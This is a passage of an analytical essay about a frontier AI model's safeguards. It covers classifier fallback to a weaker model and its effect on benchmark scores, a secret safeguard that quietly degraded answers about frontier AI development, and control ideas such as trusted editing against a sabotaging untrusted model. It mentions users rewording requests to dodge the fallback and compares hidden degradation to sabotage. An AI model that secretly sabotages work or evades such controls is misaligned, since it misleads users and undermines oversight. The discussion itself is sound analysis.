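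Switching models halfway through also protects less against sabotage than discarding the draft does. If Fable 5 had already written half of the billing program, Opus 4.8 would build on that code, and any flaw in it would stay unless Opus 4.8 noticed it.

Users pay for the switch as well. According to The Decoder, requests that went to Opus 4.8 still counted toward the bill.

### Scores that belong to two models

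Opus 4.8 did part of the work when Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the highest score at the time. Artificial Analysis discloses this. It lists a later version as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback)" and reports that the fallback models wrote about 4% of that version's output on the index.

How fallback affects a ranking depends on how the tester treats it. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone and 22.0% of all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 took part. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher in both comparisons. Separating Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's took effort because Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a log rather than in the answer.

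*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that neither kind of score is fully satisfactory. A score without the safeguards describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. That is a good reason to publish both, along with the share of tasks that fell back to the weaker model.

Anthropic does some of this for Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with safeguards and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. For cybersecurity and protein design, though, the table's Fable 5.2 column contains only Mythos 5.2's scores. These are labelled, but a customer who misses the label would expect far more from Fable 5.2 in those subjects than it delivers.

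Trusted editing would make scores harder to interpret than fallback does. With fallback, a tester can check the log to see which model answered. An edited program contains lines from both models, so the tester would have to run the weaker model alone on the same tasks to find out how much the stronger one contributed.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier models (the most advanced AI models), such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for them. The first version of the *System Card* stated that Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on these requests and that users would not see when this happened. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic altered its abilities while it was running. According to the revised card, early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated failures of reasoning.

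Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. In particular, it didn't want to help other companies build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In the original card, which Fortune (2026) quotes, the company defended the safeguard as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break the terms. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the change would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

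These are reasons for restricting such requests, but they don't explain why the restriction had to be secret. The best argument for secrecy is probably that a notice helps people get around the safeguard. Users who see the fallback can reword the request until it stops happening, but they may never realise there is a safeguard if all they see is a plausible but weaker answer. Showing an untrusted model its editor's corrections raises the same concern.

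However, secrecy also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher whose harmless request sets off a hidden safeguard wouldn't know to appeal or try another model, and Anthropic wouldn't get the complaints that could reveal its false alarms. Even though only a small percentage is affected, anyone working near the subject would have to wonder whether a bad answer was accidental or deliberate.

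Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic may use visible filters, even frustrating ones, but considers the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Fortune quotes Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access. His objection applies equally to visible and hidden restrictions.

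Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. Requests about frontier development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

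The critics had the stronger argument about secrecy. A hidden safeguard of this kind gives users work that looks finished but is worse than it should be, as a sabotaging model would. A trusted editor is meant to improve the work, but its changes should also be visible, because even a correct fix can change the shop's rules.

The system could tell the user about an edit without telling the untrusted model. It could show the shop's programmer the original and the changes, and leave both out of anything the untrusted model reads later. This would be difficult in a long conversation, because the programmer might paste the corrected code back in and ask for the next feature.
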